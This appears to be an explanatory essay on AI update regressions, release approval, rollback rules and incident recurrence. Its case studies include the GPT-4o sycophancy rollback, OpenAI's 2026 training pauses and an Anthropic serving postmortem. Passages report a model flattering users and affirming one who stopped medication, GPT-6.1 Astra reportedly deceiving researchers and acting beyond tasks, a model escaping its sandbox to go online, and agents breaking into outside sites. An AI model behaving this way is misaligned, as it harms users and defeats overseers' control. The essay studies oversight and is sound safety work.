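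The obvious remedy is to give extra weight to training examples that the old model got right. Yan and colleagues found that this reduced the NFR only from 6.4% to 5.7% on one set of images and raised it from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. *Focal distillation* worked much better. It trains the new model to imitate the old model's outputs, especially where the old model was right. For each training image, it adds the penalty

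(α + β × r) × (distance between the two models' outputs),

where r is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the developer chooses α and β. This cut the NFR to 2.4% on the first set and 2.7% on the second, while the error rate rose by less than one percentage point. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced flips even further, to 1.7% on the first set, but required about 16 times as many weights.

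*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that negative flips in classifiers are most likely when an update adds new categories. The shop would run a similar risk if it taught its chatbot a new kind of response, such as handing a conversation to staff, because the chatbot might also hand over some questions it used to answer well. *MUSCLE* (2024) applied compatibility training to language models and cut negative flips by 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. When the new model was far better than the old, as with Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, the reduction was only 1% to 5%.

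### Recent measurements on language models

Random variation in a language model's answers makes flips harder to measure. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put each of 900 test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation.

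Performance reliably declined on some questions in every comparison. Even where the average score rose, performance reliably declined on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on a test of following precise instructions. It did reliably better on 11.3% of the questions and reliably worse on 8.3%.

Asking each question only once would have misidentified many of these changes. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per question from each model, 175 answers across all the comparisons flipped from right to wrong, but only 87 of those flips were on questions where accuracy had reliably fallen. Another 115 questions with a reliable fall in accuracy showed no such flip. An engineer with a list of right-to-wrong flips should therefore rerun each question before looking for a cause.

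These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Xu and Wu left out tests on which the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong, since those would reveal little about an update. A shop whose chatbot mostly answers easy questions should expect fewer flips, though hard questions may still produce some.

Sheng and Lu measured five updates of small open models and reported flips as a share of the old model's correct answers. This share is higher than the NFR, which is a share of all cases. In the earlier example, where the old version got 90% of cases right, an NFR of 3% becomes 3.3%. The share ranged from 2.6% to 23.6% on school mathematics and from 25% to 29% on a broad multiple-choice test. The old models had answered fewer than half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses.

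They also tried keeping the old model available and sending it the 10% of questions that the new one seemed most likely to get wrong. Only one of the three cases they examined in detail showed a clear gain, of about three problems (1.8 percentage points) on a 164-problem programming test. The old model corrects some flips but gets other questions wrong that the new model would have answered correctly. Running two models also costs more, so this is at best a temporary fix.

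### Approving updates in advance

In the US, makers of medical devices generally need new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change, such as retraining a model, that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, they can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the planned updates and their tests together with the device, and the maker can then release those updates without seeking authorisation again.

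The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts: a description of each planned change, the maker's methods for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another. The 2025 version, which has the same title, keeps these parts.

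The maker must state what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a shift in the data over time. It also sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. The maker must record any failure it can't resolve and leave out the change that failed.

The maker compares each new version with both the previous version and the original, so that small losses don't accumulate. If each version were compared only with the previous one and could lose one percentage point of sensitivity, a device could lose five points over five updates without failing a test.

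The FDA describes hypothetical software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. A version that meets these conditions can go straight to hospitals. In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contained no tests for it.

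Plans of this kind suit routine improvement better than repair after an incident. A maker can specify only changes it foresees, and the FDA recommends including a limited number of specific ones, but an incident often exposes a problem that nobody foresaw. A significant repair that falls outside the plan will probably need a new submission. The delay is a serious drawback when patients are at risk, but without a new submission, a company under pressure could design both the repair and its test with nobody checking either.

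The guidance also barely covers negative flips. Makers are asked to examine vulnerable groups of patients, but an updated device can keep the same accuracy in every group and still make errors on patients the old version would have handled correctly. The most relevant item is a question about whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data through the new model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. Rollback also appears only as a question for the maker to consider.

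### A retrained model is a new release

The FDA recommends testing the entire device after a change, including the parts that the maker didn't intend to alter. Other developers have good reason to do the same. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers. In one comparison, the new version would have passed a test of accuracy alone, because its accuracy rose from 46% to 73%. But another test added extra spaces to the text, which shouldn't affect the result, and the share of cases that passed fell from 69% in the old version to 45% in the new one.

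An update can also break the software around a model. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on following precise instructions under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A program that expects an exact format could stop working after such a change, even though a person reading the answers might not notice any decline.

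The shop should be equally careful when it changes the model that grades the tests. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) used language models to judge how relevant a passage was to a search query, changing the model but not the instructions. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with human judges from 56% to 36%, while with another it raised agreement from 39% to 45%. If the shop updates its chatbot and its grader in the same week, it can't tell which caused a change in the score. It should keep the old grader for the comparison and check the new one against human judgements before relying on it.

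A retrained chatbot therefore has to pass the shop's whole test suite, however small the repair. The same applies when the model's supplier retires the old version and the shop has to move to a new one, even though the shop changed nothing itself.

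## Changing how releases are approved and watched

After a retrained chatbot passes the test suite, the shop still has to decide whether the results are good enough, how many customers get the new version first, and what would justify withdrawing it. An incident can expose a weakness in any of these decisions.

### Who may block, and on what evidence

In many companies, the people who understand a danger best can only advise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks such as cyberattacks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

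A company could let a named safety lead block a release unless the chief executive overrules the decision in writing. A safety lead who gains nothing from a launch may block too often, but anyone investigating a later incident could read in the written override who accepted the risk and why.

A lesson can also change what counts as evidence. Managers tend to discount a tester's feeling that something is wrong because it is harder to fit into a release rule than a test score. Suppose eight people at the furniture shop each try a new version, and each wrongly objects to a good version 10% of the time. If one objection could stop a release, the shop would stop 57% of good versions. Requiring three objections would reduce that to 4% and still catch 86% of versions with a fault that each tester has a 50% chance of noticing. These figures assume that the testers don't discuss their impressions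 first. Three objections could also just delay the release for a few days while somebody tries to turn the impression into a test.

### Small first releases and a rollback rule

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and enlarges that share if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI discovered the new failures of its long-running model while only a limited group inside the company was using it. An *A/B test* also splits users, but to compare how they respond to the two versions. In a *shadow test*, the new version answers real questions, but customers see only the old version's answers. Developers can catch an invented refund this way, but they can't learn how a customer would react to it.

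The first stage of a release has to last long enough for the harm to become visible. The chatbot promised the customer whose sofa was late that she would have her money within five days, so she had no reason to complain until the sixth. A one-day trial that relied on complaints would have missed the failure.

The shop should write its rollback rule before the release, when nobody is defending the new version. Suppose the repaired chatbot is expected to make an unsupported promise in 0.05% of its answers, down from 0.5% before the repair. The shop gives it to half the customers for about a week, and it produces 1,250 answers. A version that works as expected would make 0.625 such promises on average, and a version as bad as the old one would make 6.25.

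If m is the expected number and the shop rolls back after c or more, the Poisson formula gives the chance of a rollback as

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(c−1)/(c−1)!).

For a good version and a threshold of four, this is 1 − 0.535 × (1 + 0.625 + 0.195 + 0.041), or about 0.4%.

| Roll back after | False alarm in one week | At least one false alarm in a year of weekly checks | Chance of catching a version as bad as the old one in one week |
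|---|---|---|---|
| 3 unsupported promises | 2.6% | 74% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 18% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 2% | 75% |

Three is a reasonable threshold for a single trial week. If the shop plans to keep checking every week, four is better, because with a threshold of three it would probably withdraw a good version within a year.

The table assumes that the automatic check and the staff together notice every unsupported promise. If they notice only half, a threshold of four catches a version as bad as the old one 38% of the time. The rule also misses most moderate faults. A version with a rate of 0.15%, the most the shop tolerates, would trigger a rollback only 12% of the time, so the shop has to rely on the hidden test questions to catch such faults.

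A trigger helps only if the shop can act on it. Engineers should practise the rollback on the live system, because the old version may not work with a database or policy document that has since changed. Staff must also tell the affected customers, because restoring the old chatbot doesn't help someone who is still waiting for a refund.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. This eagerness to please is called *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes ChatGPT replying "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth" to a user who reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through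 the walls.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

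An invented calculation shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer still wins:

- honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
- flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Another team then adds a second signal that favors the same answers, also weighted at 20%. Tested alone, it gives the same reassuring result. With both additions, the main reward falls to 60% of the total, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. The model then learns to flatter, although neither change would have caused this by itself.

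OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its *offline evaluations*, which score a model's answers to a prepared set of questions, generally looked good. But none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour prohibited it.

The A/B test looked good for a different reason. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on a reward derived from those ratings. The model was therefore likely to get better ratings in the test, which made the result much weaker independent evidence for the release than it seemed. Running the test for longer or on more users wouldn't have fixed this, because the additional ratings would have had the same bias.

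The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

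By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. This was a quick response to a release that had reached everyone within two days. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI estimated that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A first stage limited to 1% of them would have included five million people, which would have been more than enough if OpenAI had been measuring the right thing.

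### The unexplained training fault

OpenAI's review explains the release decision much better than the training fault. It describes what evidence the company had, how the company weighed it and why the decision was wrong. Its account of training is an "early assessment" in which several changes "may have played a part". That account doesn't give the weight of the new reward or the size of the increase in sycophancy.

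OpenAI could have tested what caused the sycophancy by retraining the update without the thumbs-up reward, then without the memory changes, and measuring sycophancy each time. If it did, it hasn't published the results. Other developers who train on user ratings therefore can't tell whether to drop the ratings, give them less weight, or leave them alone and fix something else.

The corrective actions have the same weakness. The process changes OpenAI listed in May all concern testing, approval and communication, and none limits how it uses thumbs-up ratings in training. An earlier post had promised to refine "core training techniques", without specifying how. OpenAI had good reason to start with the release process, since better checks can stop the release of a sycophantic model whatever the cause, but if the cause remains, those checks have to work every time.

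### What became of the promises

In its May 2025 review, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even based on testers' impressions. It also promised to improve its evaluations and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes offer early versions to volunteers, better check whether models follow its behaviour rules, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Three months after the incident, Georgetown Law could not establish whether OpenAI had done any of this. The company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification.

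The improvement in evaluations is the easiest to confirm. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which addresses the training fault more directly than anything on its May list. A test built separately from that reward would give stronger evidence.

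In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to the standard safety tests for future models. In May, it had described this as research that was not yet part of the release process. The replays of real conversations it described in 2026, with predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, further improve its offline tests. They also help OpenAI keep its promise to check whether models follow its rules, although a low rate of 20 chosen faults doesn't show that a model follows the rules in general.

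The promise to block launches took longer to show results. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, so blocking it had a commercial cost.

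This is good evidence that misbehaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the kind of fault that prompted the promise would do so. Deception and unauthorised actions are far easier to recognise as dangerous than a slightly ingratiating tone, and OpenAI made the decision during a month of public alarm about its agents. A better test of the promise would be a model that scores well and pleases trial users but makes a few experts uneasy.

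OpenAI has kept the promise about communication at least some of the time. Its June 2025 release notes for ChatGPT's voice mode listed known limitations, including unexpected changes in tone and pitch. In August 2025 it announced that it was making GPT-5 slightly warmer, and said it had found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. It had left this kind of subtle change unannounced in April. These two examples don't show that OpenAI announces every such change, and outsiders can't count the unannounced ones.

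The remaining promises are almost impossible to check. OpenAI said it would offer early versions to volunteers "in some cases", so doing this once would keep the promise. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first. Those partners may be good at finding technical faults, but a software company is unlikely to notice how a chatbot talks to a lonely person. The public cannot see how much weight managers give to hands-on testing. OpenAI could provide some evidence by stating in each system card how many expert testers objected and why it released the model anyway.

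Georgetown Law also asked questions that the promises didn't cover: who had authorised the April update, what score would have stopped it, and how OpenAI had told affected users that they had received potentially harmful answers. A blog post about a rollback reaches people who follow AI news, so OpenAI needed to send a message in ChatGPT to reach the user who had stopped taking medication.

### OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026

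Release rules normally govern when a model reaches the public. In 2026, OpenAI applied similar rules much earlier, because its models had caused incidents while it was still training and testing them.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 18, 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold because it first wanted to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of good behaviour from smaller runs. It also reviewed paused work case by case and prioritised safety research when moving work to the more secure systems.

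A second reason for caution was Astra, a model that OpenAI hadn't yet released. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest tier for cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework. It tightened the conditions for developing the model before its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1. Acting before it was certain was the right choice, because the company could relax the controls if later tests were reassuring but couldn't undo an attack.

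The second pause followed a training run on September 20 in which a model that should have had no internet access got online. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case had assumed this couldn't happen. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In effect, OpenAI had made permission to train depend on a stated assumption, and it withdrew permission when the assumption failed. Other developers can apply the same rule without OpenAI's technology if they have written down their assumptions.

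Before resuming training, OpenAI required itself to verify that it had closed the gap and to do more *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These conditions are more specific than its statement, quoted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI didn't publish a pass mark for either condition, so outsiders couldn't tell what result would have prolonged the pause. It also judged for itself whether it had met them.

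Training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the incident. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company announced this on October 23, when outsiders could no longer influence the decision. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Such assessors could review the evidence before the next pause ends, but their judgement would be only advisory unless they had the power to delay the restart.

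The pauses have also changed the formal rules. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and Axios noted that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release.

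OpenAI reasonably expects to pause again as new problems emerge. This makes written conditions more valuable, because a company that pauses often will face growing pressure to shorten each pause.

### From an alert to a decision

Monitoring tools now largely automate observing a system, detecting problems and reporting them, but people still do much of the investigation and usually choose the response. Naveed and colleagues found this in their November 2026 review of 94 sources, of which 37 were academic and 57 came from practitioners and companies. No source covered an entire production system, so an engineer may be alerted quickly to bad answers but have little indication of whether the fault lies in the data, the model or the software that uses its output.

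Most of the evidence on generative AI came from practitioners and vendors' own claims. A developer that buys a monitoring product should therefore measure how long its staff take to fix a problem after an alert, because a vendor's detection rate doesn't measure this.

Companies sometimes have good reason not to automate a response. An automatic rollback that misfires can remove a security fix, and no program can decide whether a shop should change its refund policy. How much to automate should depend on how easily the company can reverse the action. Software can safely stop a staged release from growing, or return the first group of customers to the old version, because a mistake delays the release by a few days. People should decide whether to retrain the model or withdraw the product.

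OpenAI was right to reverse the GPT-4o update before it understood what had caused the sycophancy. But once a rollback has relieved the pressure, a developer may never finish the investigation. The developer should therefore make one person responsible for finishing it by a deadline, and shouldn't release the next version until that person has either found the cause or explained why the new version is safe even though the cause is unknown.

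Under OpenAI's August rules, when monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Engineers therefore don't have to prove that a model is dangerous before stopping an expensive run, but some pauses will be unnecessary. If a company had 40 false alarms a month and its staff could dismiss 95% of them in time, it would still stop two runs a month.

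Naveed and colleagues stress that monitoring also depends on clear responsibilities and an organisation's ability to act. The 30-minute rule will fail if the engineer who pauses a run then has to defend the lost time alone. Blameless post-mortems should cover unnecessary pauses as well as missed warnings.

### The cost of slower releases

Delaying a release also has a drawback, because customers keep using the old version with its known faults. Suppose the furniture shop's new chatbot would save $200 a week, so keeping it from half the customers for a week costs $100. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would cost $5,000 among those customers, and that the first week has an 87% chance of revealing it. Waiting that week avoids an expected loss of 0.87 × 5% × $5,000 = $217.50, which is more than the $100 cost, so the first week's delay is worth it.

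A second week costs another $100 but can catch only faults that the first week missed. Even if it caught them all, it would avoid only 0.13 × 5% × $5,000 = $32.50 in expected losses. Long waiting periods are worthwhile when harm takes time to appear or the possible loss is much larger. They can do harm when the new version fixes an urgent problem, so a release rule needs a faster route for repairs, with a small first stage and a rehearsed rollback.

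By this reasoning, delaying the GPT-4o update would have been worthwhile. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so users would have lost little by waiting a few more weeks. The possible harm included bad advice to people in a mental health crisis. Nobody has published how many people the update hurt, but with benefits this small, even uncommon harm could have justified a delay.

The 2026 pauses were far more expensive. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, published by The Next Web, reported that OpenAI wouldn't bill customers for this. A company that slows down may also lose ground to rivals. Anthropic told Axios in August that its safeguards prevented the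 kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Three weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its reassuring account of what its models had believed when they attacked real companies.

Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, argues that pausing would hurt OpenAI less than it seems because "Safety is the product". On this view, OpenAI won't last long if its models are unreliable, so pausing to fix them serves its own interests. The argument is strong for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting their files, but weaker for incidents during training, whose victims may have no dealings with the company. For example, OpenAI's customers lost nothing when its models broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had no say in whether the training should continue.

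## Why a repaired failure comes back

The furniture shop's repaired chatbot passes every test, and the shop releases it in March. In July a customer writes that her new bookcase arrived with a split shelf, and the chatbot promises her a $50 voucher that no policy supports. The shop expected a few such promises, but when staff search the July logs, they find the chatbot inventing offers about as often as it did in January. This is a *recurrence*, a new failure of the same class after corrective action.

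### Where repairs fall short

Perhaps the engineers repaired the one incident but not other failures of the same kind, as staff did when they added the line about delivery fees. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) describes a California case in which lawyers used AI tools to write a brief and cited court decisions that didn't exist. The judge asked them to explain the errors. Their revised brief still contained false citations, and the judge struck the briefs from the record. Replacing the citations a judge has noticed doesn't stop lawyers from filing others unchecked. Similarly, Waymo's early software repairs didn't stop its driverless cars from passing stopped school buses.

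A repair can also hide a deeper fault. Suppose the shop's automatic check looks for the words "refund" and "discount". Complaints stop, but the chatbot still invents offers. In July it starts calling them "vouchers", which the check doesn't catch.

Other repairs depend on people remembering something. The shop's staff agreed to update the policy document whenever the shop changes a product or courier. If they remember 98% of the time and the shop makes 50 changes a year, they have a 64% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A lawyer in a New York case over invented citations pledged not to use ChatGPT again without checking its output, but that pledge protects only that lawyer's clients. After a similar filing in Utah, the law firm dismissed the clerk who had prepared it, and probably lost some knowledge of how the error happened.

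Some repairs never get finished. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could fly first and claim the lower fare for bereaved passengers later, which the airline didn't allow. The airline admitted that the answer was misleading and said it would update the chatbot, but refused the refund until a tribunal ordered it to pay about C$812. A company can easily promise an update while a case is in the news, but few people check a year later whether it was made.

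Finally, someone can undo a repair that worked. The news site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to generate articles, after many of its AI-written stories needed corrections. By February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. At the furniture shop, an engineer might delete an odd-looking line from the chatbot's instructions without knowing it was added because of an incident.

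The shop can check for unfinished or reversed repairs in an afternoon by comparing its list of corrective actions with the system its customers are using. If every repair is still in place, the shop has to reopen the investigation.

### Argyris on errors and the rules behind them

In a 1977 Harvard Business Review article, Chris Argyris, an organisational theorist at Harvard, tried to explain why organisations correct the same kind of error again and again. He distinguished *single-loop learning*, in which people correct an error but keep the rule or goal that produced it, from *double-loop learning*, in which they also question that rule or goal. He compared single-loop learning to a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room is too cold but has no way to check whether its setting makes sense.

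The shop's engineers went somewhat beyond single-loop learning when they changed the tests and release rules. But suppose the shop also judges the support manager by the share of conversations the chatbot settles without staff. A conversation that ends with an invented voucher counts as settled, while every repair that sends more customers to staff lowers her share. She therefore has a reason to ask for looser instructions, and the failure gradually returns without anyone deciding to bring it back. The shop could change the measure to count a conversation as settled only if the chatbot made no unsupported promise.

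A practical test of which kind of learning an incident needs is whether people who followed the current rule perfectly would still produce the same failure. If somebody mistyped a price, the rule was fine and the shop should correct the price, but if everyone did their job and the chatbot still invented refunds, the rule has to change.

Argyris was mostly interested in why people avoid the larger question. He opened his article with a product that lost its maker more than $100 million, although several employees had known years earlier that it was failing. Employees passed bad news up the company slowly and softened it, because they wanted to spare themselves and their managers embarrassment. Blameless post-mortems address part of this problem, because an engineer can safely describe her own mistake in one. But she may still hesitate to write that the chief executive's launch target caused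 it.

Argyris drew mainly on case studies and his work with executives, so his distinction is more useful for examining a list of repairs than for predicting which ones will last. It also doesn't identify which rules a company should change. A company that rewrites its rules after every incident may soon have rules that contradict one another.

### Ranking corrective actions

Safety engineers rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people being careful. The "hierarchy of controls" long used in workplace safety puts removing the hazard at the top, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses a similar ranking for corrective actions after investigations in its hospitals. The table applies the idea to the shop.

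| Strength | Typical actions | At the furniture shop | How the action fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Training, warnings, new written rules | Remind staff to fill gaps in the policy document; warn customers that the chatbot can be wrong | People forget, leave or stop reading |
| Medium | Checklists, software that catches errors | Block a release until the hidden questions pass; check each answer automatically | The check misses cases, or someone switches it off |
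| Strong | Designs that prevent the error, removal of the hazard | Let the chatbot state an offer only when the order system has issued one | Someone restores the old design |

Hospital versions of the ranking usually rate a double check by a second person as a weak action, because each person tends to rely on the other. The shop's staff approve every promise of money, but they may stop reading closely after approving 200 sensible ones in a row.

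An instruction in a model's prompt also ranks near the bottom, because the model can misread it or give it less weight than another instruction. It may still be more dependable than a notice on an office wall. When Anthropic re-ran one of its 2026 incidents, for example, an explicit prohibition from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 every time.

The ranking doesn't show whether an action addresses the right cause, and a strong action against the wrong cause won't stop the failure from coming back. Strong actions also take longer and can remove something useful. The shop is right to warn its staff on the first day, as long as it keeps the case open.

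### A workaround that hid another fault

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Engineers exposed one of them by removing an old workaround. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains the sequence step by step.

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's software uses *top-p sampling*, which considers only the most probable tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

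To apply the threshold, the software first has to find the most probable tokens. It does this with an operation called *top-k*, which returns the k tokens with the highest probabilities. Top-k is slow for a model as large as Claude because the model is spread over tens of chips, which have to exchange data to rank the tokens. Anthropic therefore used *approximate top-k*, which is faster because it allows mistakes among the least probable tokens. These mistakes should hardly matter, since the software would rarely pick those tokens.

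In December 2024, engineers noticed that software running on TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, the setting at which it should always choose that token. Suppose a shop's chatbot has written "Your sofa will arrive on" and gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.401 and "Wednesday" 0.300. If the software drops "Tuesday", the chatbot writes "Wednesday" and the customer stays at home on the wrong day. Anthropic deployed a workaround for the zero-temperature case.

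The cause was a mismatch in *precision*, the number of digits the chips keep. Claude's probabilities were in a 16-bit format, which keeps between two and three significant digits. But the TPU's processor works natively with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven, so the *compiler* (the program that turns code into chip instructions) converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. As a result, steps that should have found the same most probable token were comparing slightly different numbers.

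In a simplified version, "Tuesday" is the most probable token, with a probability of 0.401, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4004. One step finds the highest probability using the unrounded value and gets 0.401. Another step keeps only the tokens that reach this maximum, but it uses the rounded value for "Tuesday". Because 0.4004 is less than 0.401, this step drops "Tuesday", although the most probable token should always be kept.

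By August 2025 Anthropic's engineers had traced the mismatch to a compiler setting that is on by default and was working as intended. Late that month they deployed rewritten sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and they removed the December workaround because they believed they had dealt with the root cause.

They had dealt with only one cause. The approximate top-k operation had a separate fault that sometimes made it return completely wrong results, in some cases omitting the most probable token. This happened only with certain model configurations and *batch sizes* (the number of requests a chip handles together). The workaround had also been accidentally hiding this fault for about eight months.

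While the workaround was in place, nobody could tell from Claude's answers whether it was suppressing one fault or two. Testing the system without the workaround under many conditions before removing it could easily have missed this fault, which came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and code that reproduced the fault on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors. It would have been safer to remove the workaround for a small share of traffic first and, over time, log every case in which the software discarded the most probable token.

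Keeping the workaround forever would have been a poor alternative, because the next engineer to work on the code would have known even less about why it was there.

### Repairing one model at a time

Anthropic first saw the top-k fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on September 4. It did the same for Claude Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user complaints that matched the fault. Its engineers could not reproduce the problem in Claude Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there too as a precaution. If they had taken that precaution for every model on September 4, Opus 3 users might have avoided a week of bad answers.

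The permanent repair was much stronger. During the investigation, engineers found that exact top-k no longer slowed the system down as badly as it once had, so they switched to it and accepted a small loss of efficiency. They also moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. Exact top-k removes the hazard without relying on anyone to remember it. The switch also fits Argyris's description of double-loop learning, because Anthropic dropped the assumption that exact sorting was too slow, which had stopped being true without anyone noticing.

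Another of the three faults, a wrong setting on the TPU servers, began on August 25 and sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which Anthropic reported 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1, ending with a rollback on August 28. The dates match this fault, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until September 2. Here too, Anthropic seems to have repaired one model several days before another with the same problem.

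### Why users noticed first

The remaining fault lasted longest. From August 5, Anthropic's software sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had many messages go to the wrong kind.

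A hypothetical calculation shows why the early complaints looked like noise. Suppose users complain about 1% of correctly routed answers and about 20% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall complaint rate is 0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 20% = 1.15%, a rise small enough to come from a busy week or a critical post on social media. With 16% misrouted, the rate is 0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 20% = 4.04%, which would be hard to overlook. But on the wrong servers the rate is 20% from the first day, so a company that counts complaints separately for each group of servers could detect such a fault weeks earlier, without reading any conversations.

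Anthropic's privacy controls are worth having, but they made the problem harder to investigate by limiting when engineers could read conversations, especially ones users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic's evaluations also didn't detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change.

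Willison notes that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. Staff who have read many mistaken reports will doubt the next one, so companies need a way to check the model that doesn't depend on how believable the complaints sound.

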